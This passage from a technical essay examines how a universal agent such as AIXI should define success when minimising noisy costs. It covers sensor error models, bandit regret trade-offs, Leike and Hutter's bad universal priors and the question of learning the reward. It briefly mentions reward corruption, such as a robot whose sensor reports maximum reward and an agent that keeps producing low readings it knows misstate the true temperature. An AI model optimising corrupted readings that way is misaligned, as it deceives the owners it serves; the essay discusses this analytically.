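$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,y_1\ldots y_T)\,=\,z_1\ldots z_T}2^{-\ell(q)}\,F(q,\,y_1\ldots y_T)$$

The function F takes a program and a series of actions, and returns the total of the underlying values. Somebody has to write F so that it handles programs that work in very different ways. One program might simulate the air in the store molecule by molecule, so F would have to calculate the temperature from the molecules' speeds. Another might keep the temperature in a table. A third might only turn bits from its tape into readings, without representing a store at all, and F must still return a number for it. Hibbard's matching of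 descriptions to parts of a model is an attempt at such a function, and it can fail because programs can represent the same thing differently or not represent it at all.

A designer can avoid most of this by giving up the universal prior and allowing only models of the form z = f(y) + error. Every hypothesis then includes an f, but the readings alone cannot determine it, because adding one degree to f everywhere and subtracting one from every error leaves them unchanged. Models in Bayesian optimisation usually assume that the errors average zero for every action, so the agent can learn f(y) by repeating y.

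### Using several sensors, error models and calibration

A second sensor can replace part of this assumption with evidence. Suppose that two instruments measure the same trial and return z and z′, each with an error that averages zero. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true cost, the average of the product z·z′ is the average of the true cost squared. When option B's cost really varies, accurate instruments show either 1 and 1 or 4 and 4, and the average product is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. When the cost is always 2.5 and the instruments err independently, the four pairs of readings are equally likely, and the average is (1 + 4 + 4 + 16)/4 = 6.25. A reward of −z·z′ is therefore right in both cases on average, and the designer need not know which one applies. (This is standard statistics, applied here to the example.)

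The two instruments must not share their errors. Two thermometers in the same cold draught will agree but both be wrong, and the agent will mistake the temperature of the draught for that of the store. The majority vote among three thermometers has the same weakness. If at most one is faulty, any two that agree must be right, but this assumption fails if one draught can affect all three.

If the designer knows how an instrument errs, one sensor is enough. The designer can subtract a known bias from each reading. If the cost is the square of the measured value, the designer can subtract the known noise variance σ² from the squared reading and set the reward to −(z² − σ²). With readings of 1 and 4 and a variance of 2.25, the average cost is (−1.25 + 13.75)/2 = 6.25, which is the square of the true value, 2.5. The correction is wrong if σ² includes real variation in the measured value, or if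 the noise variance differs between actions and the designer uses one figure for all of them.

Even a rough error model can be useful. If every setting's mean reading is accurate to within half a degree, an agent that chooses the setting with the lowest mean reading ends up at most one degree above the best. The corrupted-reward paper considers such an assumption and rejects it, because its examples include a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then reports the maximum. The assumption is much more reasonable for a thermometer that the agent cannot reach.

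Calibration is a way to obtain an error model. The owner of the cold store can put the thermometer in a mixture of ice and water, which is at 0 degrees. If it shows −2, the owner adds two degrees to later readings. The ice bath corresponds to the safe state in the decoupled setting, since the owner knows the true value there without relying on the thermometer. But the correction applies in the store only if the thermometer has the same error there as in the bath. At setting B, where the error comes from cold air blowing on the thermometer, a test in the bath would not reveal it. The owner would have to take a second, trusted thermometer into the store and hold it out of the draught.

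## Whether one definition can serve the purpose of another

AIXI can learn the sum objective more easily than the final-choice objective. A designer who wants a good final choice might therefore reward every outcome during the trials, then use the action the agent has come to prefer. If this worked well enough, the choice between the two objectives would hardly matter.

### A low total limits the final choice

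Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, examine whether one definition can serve the purpose of another in bandit problems. They contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease, where the result for every patient matters, with tests of a face cream, where only the product that goes on sale matters.

Suppose there are K options, and option i fails with a fixed probability q_i that the agent doesn't know. A failure costs 1 and a success costs 0. Let Δ_i be the amount by which q_i exceeds the lowest failure rate. The agent makes n trials, using option I_t in trial t, and then recommends an option J_n. Its cumulative regret R_n and simple regret r_n are

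$$R_n=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{I_1}+\cdots+\Delta_{I_n}],\qquad r_n=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{J_n}]$$

(Bubeck and colleagues maximise rewards, so the signs are reversed here.) Now suppose that a strategy guarantees R_n ≤ C·ε(n) in every problem of this kind, where ε is some function of n and the constant C may depend on the problem. Take any three or more different failure rates, none of them zero. The theorem states that one can assign these rates to the options in such an order that

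$$r_n\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two best options and D does not depend on n. When ε grows more slowly, the guaranteed cumulative regret is lower but the bound on the simple regret is higher. The order of the options matters because an agent that always uses and recommends the first option has no regret if that option is the best.

The proof uses an unlucky case in which the best option and the worst one have both failed in every trial. The agent then cannot distinguish the best option from one that always fails. The guarantee also covers problems in which that option does always fail, where each trial of it adds to the regret, so the agent cannot try it often. The same holds for the worst option, so the agent tries each only about ε(n) times, up to a constant. An option with failure rate q fails m times in a row with probability q^m, so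 the probability of the unlucky case shrinks only exponentially in ε(n). When it occurs, the agent has no evidence about which of the two options is better. Exchanging them gives another problem with the same data, and in at least one of the two problems the agent misses the best option at least half the time, adding at least Δ to the regret with each miss.

For example, suppose the failure rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent gives up on the first and third options after five failures each, the unlucky case has probability 0.2⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about one in 5,300. If it gives up after ten failures each, the probability is about one in 28 million. The extra trials make the final choice much safer, but most of them go to options that look bad, which the sum objective discourages.

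### How fast each regret falls

In a fixed problem, the cumulative regret of a good strategy grows like ln n, and Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no strategy with reliably low regret can do better. With ε(n) = ln n, the bound becomes a constant times n^(−D), so the simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n.

Bubeck and colleagues analyse one such strategy, UCB(α), where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". For costs, it takes each option's average so far, subtracts an allowance of √(α ln t / m), and uses the option with the lowest result. Here t is the number of the current trial and m is how often the agent has already used that option. With α = 2, at the 1,000th trial, the allowance is 0.53 for an option used 50 times and 0.17 for one used 500 times, so the agent occasionally returns to options that it has neglected. They compare UCB(α) with uniform sampling, which uses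 all options equally often:

| Strategy and recommendation | Cumulative regret | Simple regret in a fixed problem | Simple regret in the worst problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, then the option with the best average | proportional to n | at most about e^(−cn) | at most about √(K ln K / n) |
| UCB(α), then the option used most | at most about α ln n | at most about n^(−2(α−1)) | at most about √(αK ln n / n) |

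The table leaves out constant factors, and c depends on the gaps between the options. With failure rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and 3,000 trials, uniform sampling causes 1,000 more failures on average than using the best option throughout. Under the paper's bounds, UCB(2) causes at most about 307 more. The corresponding upper bounds on the simple regret are below 10^(−39) for uniform sampling and about 0.000003 for UCB(2). The calculation is new, but it uses the formulas of Bubeck and colleagues. The simple regret bound is far smaller for uniform sampling, but both bounds are too small for the difference to matter when choosing a treatment or a car design.

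Bubeck and colleagues also warn that the theorem, though it holds for every n, is informative only for large n. With many options and a moderate number of trials, UCB can do better even for the final choice, because uniform sampling spends most of its trials on clearly bad options. In their simulations with 20 options, the simple regret became too small to measure before uniform sampling could overtake UCB. Uniform sampling is not the best method for a final choice anyway. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a strategy called Successive Rejects, which drops one of the K options after each of K − 1 phases and is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

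The last column of the table shows almost no conflict, because no strategy can guarantee a worst-case simple regret below about √(K/n), and both strategies come close to this. In the hardest problems, the gaps are too small for n trials to detect, so a wrong choice loses little reward. This is why other papers can seem to contradict the theorem. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025), for instance, states that there is no fundamental trade-off, since algorithms optimal for cumulative regret can also achieve optimal simple regret up to constant factors. That is consistent with the worst-case rates, but in a fixed problem a power of n and an exponential differ by much more than a constant factor.

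### Agreement in the long run

There is also a simple way to turn a low total into a good final choice. After n trials, the agent picks one of them at random and recommends the option it used there. An option that it used in 80% of the trials thus has an 80% chance of being recommended. The expected loss of the recommendation is then the average loss of the trials:

$$r_n=\frac{R_n}{n}$$

If an agent picks one of its past trials at random and recommends the option it chose in that trial, its expected simple regret equals its average regret per trial. A cumulative regret of 20 after 1,000 trials therefore gives an expected simple regret of 0.02, and if the average regret falls to zero, so does the expected simple regret. This rule usually does worse than recommending the option with the highest average reward, but it needs no assumption about how the agent chose its trials.

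Bubeck and colleagues also prove the opposite direction. They take a method that finds good final choices and divide time into blocks. Block t has one trial for exploration, followed by t uses of the option that the method currently recommends. About 100 of the first 5,000 trials are exploratory. The share of exploratory trials keeps falling and the recommendations keep improving, so the average regret falls to zero. The equivalence holds even with infinitely many options. If the options are countable, as Hutter assumes for the points in function minimisation, some strategy drives both kinds of regret to zero for every distribution of readings between 0 and 1.

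This agreement does not extend to the best-outcome objective. In the example where A always gives a loss of 2 and B gives a loss of 1 or 4, an agent that minimises total loss always chooses A, so it never gets a loss below 2, however many trials it has. A longer horizon also doesn't help when an instrument's error differs between actions, because the agent becomes more and more certain that the wrong action is best.

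### Short horizons

Most actual tasks end before the long run begins. In the earlier two-option example, A fails half the time and B is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.4 or 0.7. Consider a plan that tries B up to twice, switches to A for good at the first failure, and keeps B if both trials succeed. As calculated earlier, the trials add 0.05 failures on average and then prevent 0.009 in each later cycle, so they need at least six later cycles to pay off. Under the sum objective, the plan therefore beats always using A only from T = 8 on. With eight cycles it gives 3.996 failures instead of 4, and with seven it gives 3.505 instead of 3.5. An agent that can also drop B after later failures does slightly better and already gains at T = 7, but by only 0.00006 failures. With six cycles or fewer, the best way to minimise the sum is never to try B. (These calculations are not from the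 literature.)

The final-choice agent gains from two trials at once, so it tests B twice even with only three cycles. A designer who used the sum objective instead would get an agent that learns nothing about B.

With 11 cycles, both agents try B, but they still differ:

| Plan for 11 cycles | Expected failures in total | Expected failure rate of the last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always use A | 5.500 | 0.500 |
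| Try B up to twice, keep it after two successes | 5.469 | 0.491 |
| Test B ten times, then choose | 5.973 | 0.473 |

The third plan is worse than never trying B if all failures count equally, but it is the best of the three if, for example, a thousand people will use the last choice. Neither plan can replace the other here, although the regrets agree in the limit.

### Pursuing both aims

An agent may need both to keep regret low during its trials and to identify the best option at the end. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, study how to balance these aims over a fixed number of trials, T. They count any final choice other than the best option as a failure, even if it is nearly as good. They prove that no algorithm can be optimal for both aims. An algorithm with the lowest possible long-run cumulative regret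 picks the wrong option with probability at least of order 1/T, whereas the best identification methods make this probability exponentially small. Their own algorithm has a parameter that shrinks or widens the allowance for uncertainty, so the user can move from one aim towards the other.

Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, let the experimenter stop at any time and give one option to everyone who remains. For very large populations, they find that the two aims require almost the same behaviour. The agent should divide its exploration among the inferior options so that the evidence against each grows equally fast. The costs affect only the share of trials that goes to the best option. In a simulation with six options and 100 million people, giving the best option a smaller share made the experiment much shorter and hardly changed the total regret. They add that their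 results are unsuitable for small populations or for options that are nearly impossible to tell apart, so the results clearly do not apply to the example with A and B and a horizon of eight.

Later work mostly confirms that the conflict is mild in worst-case terms. *Beyond ATE* (2025) studies A/B tests, which compare versions of a product or treatment. In its method, either exploration or regret minimisation takes up at least half the rounds, and either is enough for the best rate of loss after the test. *Simultaneous Near-Optimal Region Identification in Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) gives one procedure that reaches the best worst-case rates for both regrets, up to logarithmic factors. But if the user also wants a map of all the nearly optimal points, the cumulative regret must rise as the map becomes more accurate. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) analyses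 a similar trade-off between regret and accurate estimates of the options.

The conflict becomes serious again if the best option during the trials may not be the best one afterwards. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, consider a firm that earns rewards while experimenting for N rounds, then commits to one option for the remaining T − N. Conditions change between the two phases, for example because of a new law, and the firm knows in advance how this will affect the rewards. If both phases are long, the lowest possible worst-case regret is about K^(1/3)(T − N)^(2/3).

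A rough calculation gives this rate. Reserving x trials to study the later choice adds at most about x to the regret, and leaves a simple regret of about √(K/x) in each of the T − N later rounds. The total, x + (T − N)√(K/x), is lowest when x is of the order of K^(1/3)(T − N)^(2/3). With ten options and a million later rounds, this is about 20,000 trials, and the total regret is of the same order. An ordinary bandit problem with a million trials has a worst-case regret of about √(KT), or 3,200. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. Jiang and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve the best worst-case rate by fixing the number of reserved trials beforehand, so adjusting it along the way does not improve that rate.

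### Environments without a second try

All these results assume that an option stays available and that trying it changes nothing else, which need not be true in AIXI's environments. The lower bound of Bubeck and colleagues applies to every strategy, including AIXI when its environment is a bandit. But the bound assumes a guarantee of low cumulative regret, which Hutter does not prove for AIXI.

The long-run agreement also holds for an AIXI-style agent whose hypotheses include only bandit problems. According to Hutter, if some policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every environment in a class, then a Bayesian agent like AIXI with that class as its hypotheses does so too. He lists bandits among the classes for which such a policy exists. Simple regret would then fall to zero if the agent recommended a randomly drawn past action.

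No such policy exists for AIXI's full class of environments. Hutter's example has two environments and two actions. In one environment, starting with action 0 leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and starting with action 1 leads to "hell", where every reward is 0. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. The agent finds out which environment it is in only after its first action, which it can't undo, so no agent can do well in both.

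Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, by comparing each of AIXI's actions with what an agent that knew the environment would do from the same position. Once AIXI is in hell, all actions are equally good, so entering it is AIXI's only mistake. He conjectures that the share of wrong decisions tends to zero in all relevant environments. Even if he is right, AIXI's total reward may still be poor, and its final reward may be as bad as possible.

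Irreversible effects also change the final-choice objective itself, since trials are no longer free. Suppose that each failure of B has a small probability p of ruining both options, so that everything fails from then on. The plan that tries B up to twice has a 0.775 chance of seeing a failure, and ruin raises the final failure rate from 0.5 to 1. The expected rate of the last choice is therefore 0.491 + 0.775 × 0.5 × p. If p is above about 2.3%, this is more than 0.5, and an agent that cares only about its last choice should never try B. (This extension of the example is new.)

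## Whether the theory of universal agents can choose the definition

Hutter attributes the variety of objectives to the ambiguity of the word "minimise", not to his theory. Each meaning of the word defines a specific problem, and AIXI can maximise the corresponding reward.

Hutter (2009) makes a similar point about AI in general in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, but driving a car would not, because somebody would first have to define the problem. The problem of minimising a noisy cost also has to be defined first.

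However, Hutter also presents AIXI in his 2000 paper as a formal solution for cases where neither the goal nor the environment is known in advance. If AIXI can handle an unknown goal, perhaps the theory can also find the right definition of success.

### Optimal for every reward

AIXI's optimality gives no reason to choose one reward over another, because AIXI is optimal for whichever reward it is given. According to *From AGI to ASI*, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. This result compares agents that are all trying to earn the same reward.

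With the two crystal processes, for example, the agent that uses only A is optimal for the total, and the agent that mostly uses B is optimal for the best outcome. Each agent does worse than the other on the measure for which it isn't optimal.

A designer also cannot choose between objectives by comparing how much reward AIXI expects from each. Halving every reward halves the expected total without changing AIXI's actions. If the designer gave a reward of 1 in every cycle whatever happened, AIXI would get the highest possible total and have no reason to search.

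### What is easy to learn

AIXI can learn the sum objective more easily than the final-choice objective, but this doesn't by itself justify choosing the sum. AIXI would learn even faster if it got 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and that reward is unrelated to costs.

Ease of learning can still matter to a designer who already knows what they want. A car maker who gives early trials a small weight accepts a slightly wrong objective in return for an agent that can learn it. The maker can judge whether this is worthwhile only because they already know they want a good final design.

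### The choice of universal machine

AIXI's optimality also depends on its prior, which depends on the universal machine U that runs the programs. The choice of U hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translation program of fixed length. Changing U therefore changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

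A "dogmatic" prior can be built around any computable policy, such as "always try point 0". It uses an environment that behaves as the ordinary universal prior ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. It is still a universal prior because it includes every computable environment.

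The greedy example shows the effect. Leike and Hutter require rewards between 0 and 1, so a cost z from 1 to 4 becomes r = (4 − z)/3. The agent has found f(0) = 2 and has come to expect a reward of ⅔ per cycle there. If ε is 0.1, the threatening environment is ten times as probable as ξ, so its probability is 10/11. Trying point 1 earns nothing if the threat is real and at most 1 per cycle if it is not, so it is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09 per cycle. AIXI therefore stays at 0, even with a million cycles left. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.)

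Experience does not correct this mistake. As long as the agent stays at 0, both hypotheses predict the same readings, so their relative probability never changes. The agent would have to try point 1 to disprove the threat. Leike and Hutter prove that it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

A second construction, the "indifference" prior, makes all actions equally good for an AIXI agent with a finite horizon T. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Every program for the new machine begins with T extra bits, and the machine swaps the agent's action in cycle k if the k-th bit is 1. All strings of T bits have the same weight, so the environment receives every sequence of actions with equal probability, whatever the agent does.

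With a finite horizon, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter's theorem allows cycles to have zero weight, so it covers both equal weights and weight on the last cycle alone. Applying it to these objectives is new. In the example with options A and B and 11 cycles, an AIXI with the sum objective would test B ten times on one machine, and an AIXI with the final-choice objective would never try B on another. This is the reverse of what each agent should do given the example's original beliefs. Choosing a reward therefore doesn't determine how AIXI will behave until somebody fixes U.

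Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is, including one that never does anything. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that, once the two first act differently, always rewards the policy and never rewards the rival.

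These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Requiring it to run the programs of some reference machine with little extra code would not exclude the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1, which by their formula needs only four extra bits per program. Somebody would also still have to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter also mention Markus Müller's attempt to let universal machines simulate one another at random and see which come up most often in the long run. It failed because the process has no stable distribution.

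Adding exploration helps in the long run. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, due to Tor Lattimore, which explores more than AIXI does. The gap between its expected future reward and the best possible, averaged over time, shrinks to zero whichever machine one chooses. But an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap in which all actions are equally bad, since the best possible reward is then low too. The standard also gives no guarantee for a car maker with ten prototypes, because it concerns only the limit of infinitely many cycles.

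A version of AIXI that looks only one cycle ahead can withstand the dogmatic prior in some tasks. It succeeds at predicting sequences because the threat of permanent punishment does not affect its choices. But the same greedy agent gets stuck when it minimises a function, so a guarantee for one task is a poor reason to choose the same horizon for another.

Even if somebody found a natural universal Turing machine, AIXI would be a single agent only for a given reward, and there would still be as many agents as rewards.

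### Performance in optimisation

One could also ask which definition leads to good search under a universal prior. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) study how well search methods can do when simple functions are more probable. The functions map a finite set X of points to a finite set of values. A search method tries one new point after another, and a performance measure assigns a number to the resulting list of values.

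Everitt and colleagues mainly measure optimisation time, the number of trials until the method first hits the best possible value. They also mention measures from other work, such as the best value among the first k trials, which is the same as the best-outcome objective, or how many of those k values pass a threshold. They prefer optimisation time mainly because it suits results about very large sets of points. That is a good reason in mathematical work, but it doesn't apply to a car maker choosing a measure.

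David Wolpert and William Macready proved in their "no free lunch" theorem that if all functions are equally probable, all methods that never repeat a point perform equally well on average, by any measure. With Hutter's 16 equally likely functions, for example, it makes no difference whether the agent starts with point 0 or point 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that under the universal distribution, a universal prior over functions, some optimisation methods do better than others once the set of points to search, X, is large enough. They consider functions that have a good value at one point, the "needle", and the same bad value everywhere else. A function with the needle at the first point has a short description. If there are 1,024 points, some needle positions take about ten bits to describe, which makes those functions roughly a thousand times less probable than the first (ignoring constants).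 It therefore helps to check the points with short descriptions first. They prove that this "free lunch" exists for at least one performance measure, and also for optimisation time specifically.

This advantage is limited, however, because a simple function can still be hard to minimise. When all needle positions are equally likely, any method needs (|X| + 1)/2 trials on average, or 512.5 for 1,024 points, because every miss returns the same value. The universal distribution gives each needle function at least a fixed fraction of its probability under this uniform distribution. The expected optimisation time under the universal distribution therefore grows in proportion to the number of points, even for a method that no computer could run.

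They prove a more general limit for methods that a computer can run. A short program can simulate the method on all functions and print the one on which it does worst, so that function has a short description and a fixed share of the probability, however large X is. On any measure for which an algorithm can compare two lists of values, the expected score is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the worst possible score (higher scores are worse). The fraction may be tiny, around 2^(−100) for a method with a 100-bit description, so they consider the result mainly of theoretical importance. If the measure is the lowest value found and all values lie between 1 and 4, the result is almost uninformative, since the worst score is 4 for any number of points.

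None of these results ranks the measures. Each theorem either assumes a measure or holds for a broad class of them. Whether any method has an advantage can even depend on the measure, since for the same set of functions all methods may tie on one measure and differ on another.

The paper also assumes that there is no noise, and its rule against repeated trials depends on this assumption. Everitt and colleagues note that the rule does no harm without noise, which is true when the aim is to find the best point. Under the sum objective, though, the agent keeps its total low by returning to a good point, so the rule would matter even without noise. With noise, the rule would also forbid the second trial of option B, which was the first trial with any value.

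Optimisation time itself becomes ambiguous when readings are noisy. Suppose that the lowest cost is 1 and that readings have an error of −1, 0 or +1. The agent may try the best point and read 2, then try a point with a cost of 2 and read 1. One could stop the clock when the agent first tries the best point, when it first gets a reading of 1, or when it can say with some confidence which point is best. Extending the theorems to noise would mean choosing among these first, and they differ in much the same way as the objectives do. (The example is not from the paper.)

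### Treating the reward function as unknown

The designer may not need to choose a definition of reward, because AIXI could work out the right objective. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the agent considers every computable reward function and updates the probability of each as it receives observations and rewards. The paper describes each reward as partial information about the task.

Rewards can identify an objective quickly. Suppose that an agent has three cycles and reads 3, 1 and 2, while the underlying values are 3, 2 and 2. If the starting value for the best-outcome objective is 4, it would receive the following rewards (an example constructed from the earlier definitions):

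| Objective behind the rewards | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the readings | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Final choice | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Best outcome | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the underlying values | −3 | −2 | −2 |

After the first reward, the agent can tell apart all the objectives except the two sums, and after the second it can tell those apart too. But it can learn the objective only because somebody is already calculating the rewards from one of these rules. In the last row, that person must also know the underlying values. If that person has not chosen between the total and the best result, the agent cannot learn from the rewards which one is right.

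*From AGI to ASI* also treats part of the choice as something AIXI does not learn. It notes that when a task has no fixed length, there is no unique optimal trade-off between early and late rewards, and it lists a horizon or a discounting scheme among AIXI's assumptions. The sum objective and the final-choice objective differ in how they weight early and late rewards. A designer can build these weights into the rewards, as Hutter does, but still has to choose them.

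Other evidence could show what a person wants. One could ask the owner of a search to compare complete records of four costs:

- 2, 2, 2, 2 or 4, 4, 1, 3. Only someone who cares about the best outcome prefers the second record.
- 2, 2, 2, 2 or 4, 4, 4, 1. Someone who cares about the best outcome or about the last one prefers the second record, while someone who cares about the total prefers the first.

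The two answers together distinguish the three objectives. A further question would test for the underlying-value objective: would the owner rather have a store at 3.5 degrees with a correct thermometer, or one at 4 degrees with a thermometer that shows 3? (These questions are an illustration.)

AIXI would use the answers only to predict its rewards. If it learned that the owner cares about the true temperature but rewards low readings, it would keep producing low readings. An agent like Dewey's, which is uncertain about its utility function, could act on the answers directly, though it might still be unable to tell a preference from a misperception.

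The method also requires the owner to have a preference. An owner who has never thought about whether the total or the last result matters may answer at random, or answer differently next week. More questions might show whether the owner has a stable preference yet.

### What Hutter lists as open

Hutter's lists of open problems do not include this one. The web page for Hutter (2005), *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, offers prizes for solving several problems from the book, but none concerns noisy function values or the choice of reward. Two come from chapter 6, which covers function minimisation and other classes of tasks. One is to prove bounds on AIXI's losses or related optimality results, for a prize of 100 to 500 euros. The other is to determine whether certain error bounds still hold once the agent has collected data.

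According to Hutter's 2009 paper, the book first states each class of tasks in its natural form and then translates it into rewards. The objective is therefore part of the task statement, before AIXI is applied.

The 2009 paper's list covers induction, AIXI's optimality, its uniqueness and the definition of intelligence. Noise appears once, in a question about irrelevant observations. Hutter defines an observation as irrelevant if it neither affects rewards nor carries information about future observations, like static on a camera that the agent does not need. He expects AIXI to cope with such noise if a computable process generates it. The error in a cost reading differs from such noise because it is mixed with information about f and, under the sum objective, also changes the reward.

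Another item on the 2009 list names four parameters of AIXI: the possible actions, the possible observations, the horizon and the universal machine. The page for the 2005 book, by contrast, describes AIXI as having no adjustable parameters. Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the four but had no proof, and he ranked the problem last in importance. Leike and Hutter later showed how much the choice of machine can matter, and the greedy example shows the same for the horizon. The reward is not among the four parameters, presumably because AIXI receives it from outside.

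The proposal most relevant to the choice of objective is to restrict the Legg-Hutter measure to particular classes of tasks and compare it with the standard performance measures for each class. For noisy minimisation, this comparison would first require an agreed standard measure.

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook of about 500 pages. Its abstract describes progress on the theory and on practical approximations. The abstract does not mention noisy functions or the choice of reward, but it is weak evidence about what a book of that length contains.

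### Missing theorems and missing facts

Some of the gaps are ordinary mathematical problems, such as how many noisy trials AIXI needs under the sum objective on a given machine, or how much advantage a search method can have when readings are noisy. Solving them doesn't require anyone to decide what they want. They have answers once the objective, the noise and the prior are fixed, though the proofs may be hard.

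The choice of the objective is not a problem of this kind. Suppose that a theorem could name the right reward from the environment, the available actions, the horizon and the prior. A laboratory that needs one good crystal and a factory that uses every crystal may have the same two processes, the same four trials and the same knowledge. The theorem would give both the same reward, although the laboratory should mostly use B and the factory should use only A. (This argument is not from the literature.)

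One could object that a full description of the environment would include what happens to the crystals afterwards. But it would then also include the people who use them, and the theorem would need a rule for whose wishes count and how to read them from the description. Choosing that rule means deciding whom the agent should serve. Once somebody has decided that, facts about the factory can settle the rest, such as whether workers can throw bad crystals away.

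If a thermometer is faulty, a second instrument may reveal the store's true temperature, but no instrument can measure whether the total or the best result ought to count.

In his 2009 list, Hutter also suggests looking for axioms from which AIXI would follow, which would make its assumptions explicit. One such axiom is that the importance of one outcome never depends on the others. Under standard technical conditions, the objective must then be a sum with one term for each outcome, which excludes the best-outcome objective. But the laboratory has good reason to reject this axiom, because it cares whether the next crystal has a resistance of 2 or 4 before it has a good one, but not once it has one with a resistance of 1.
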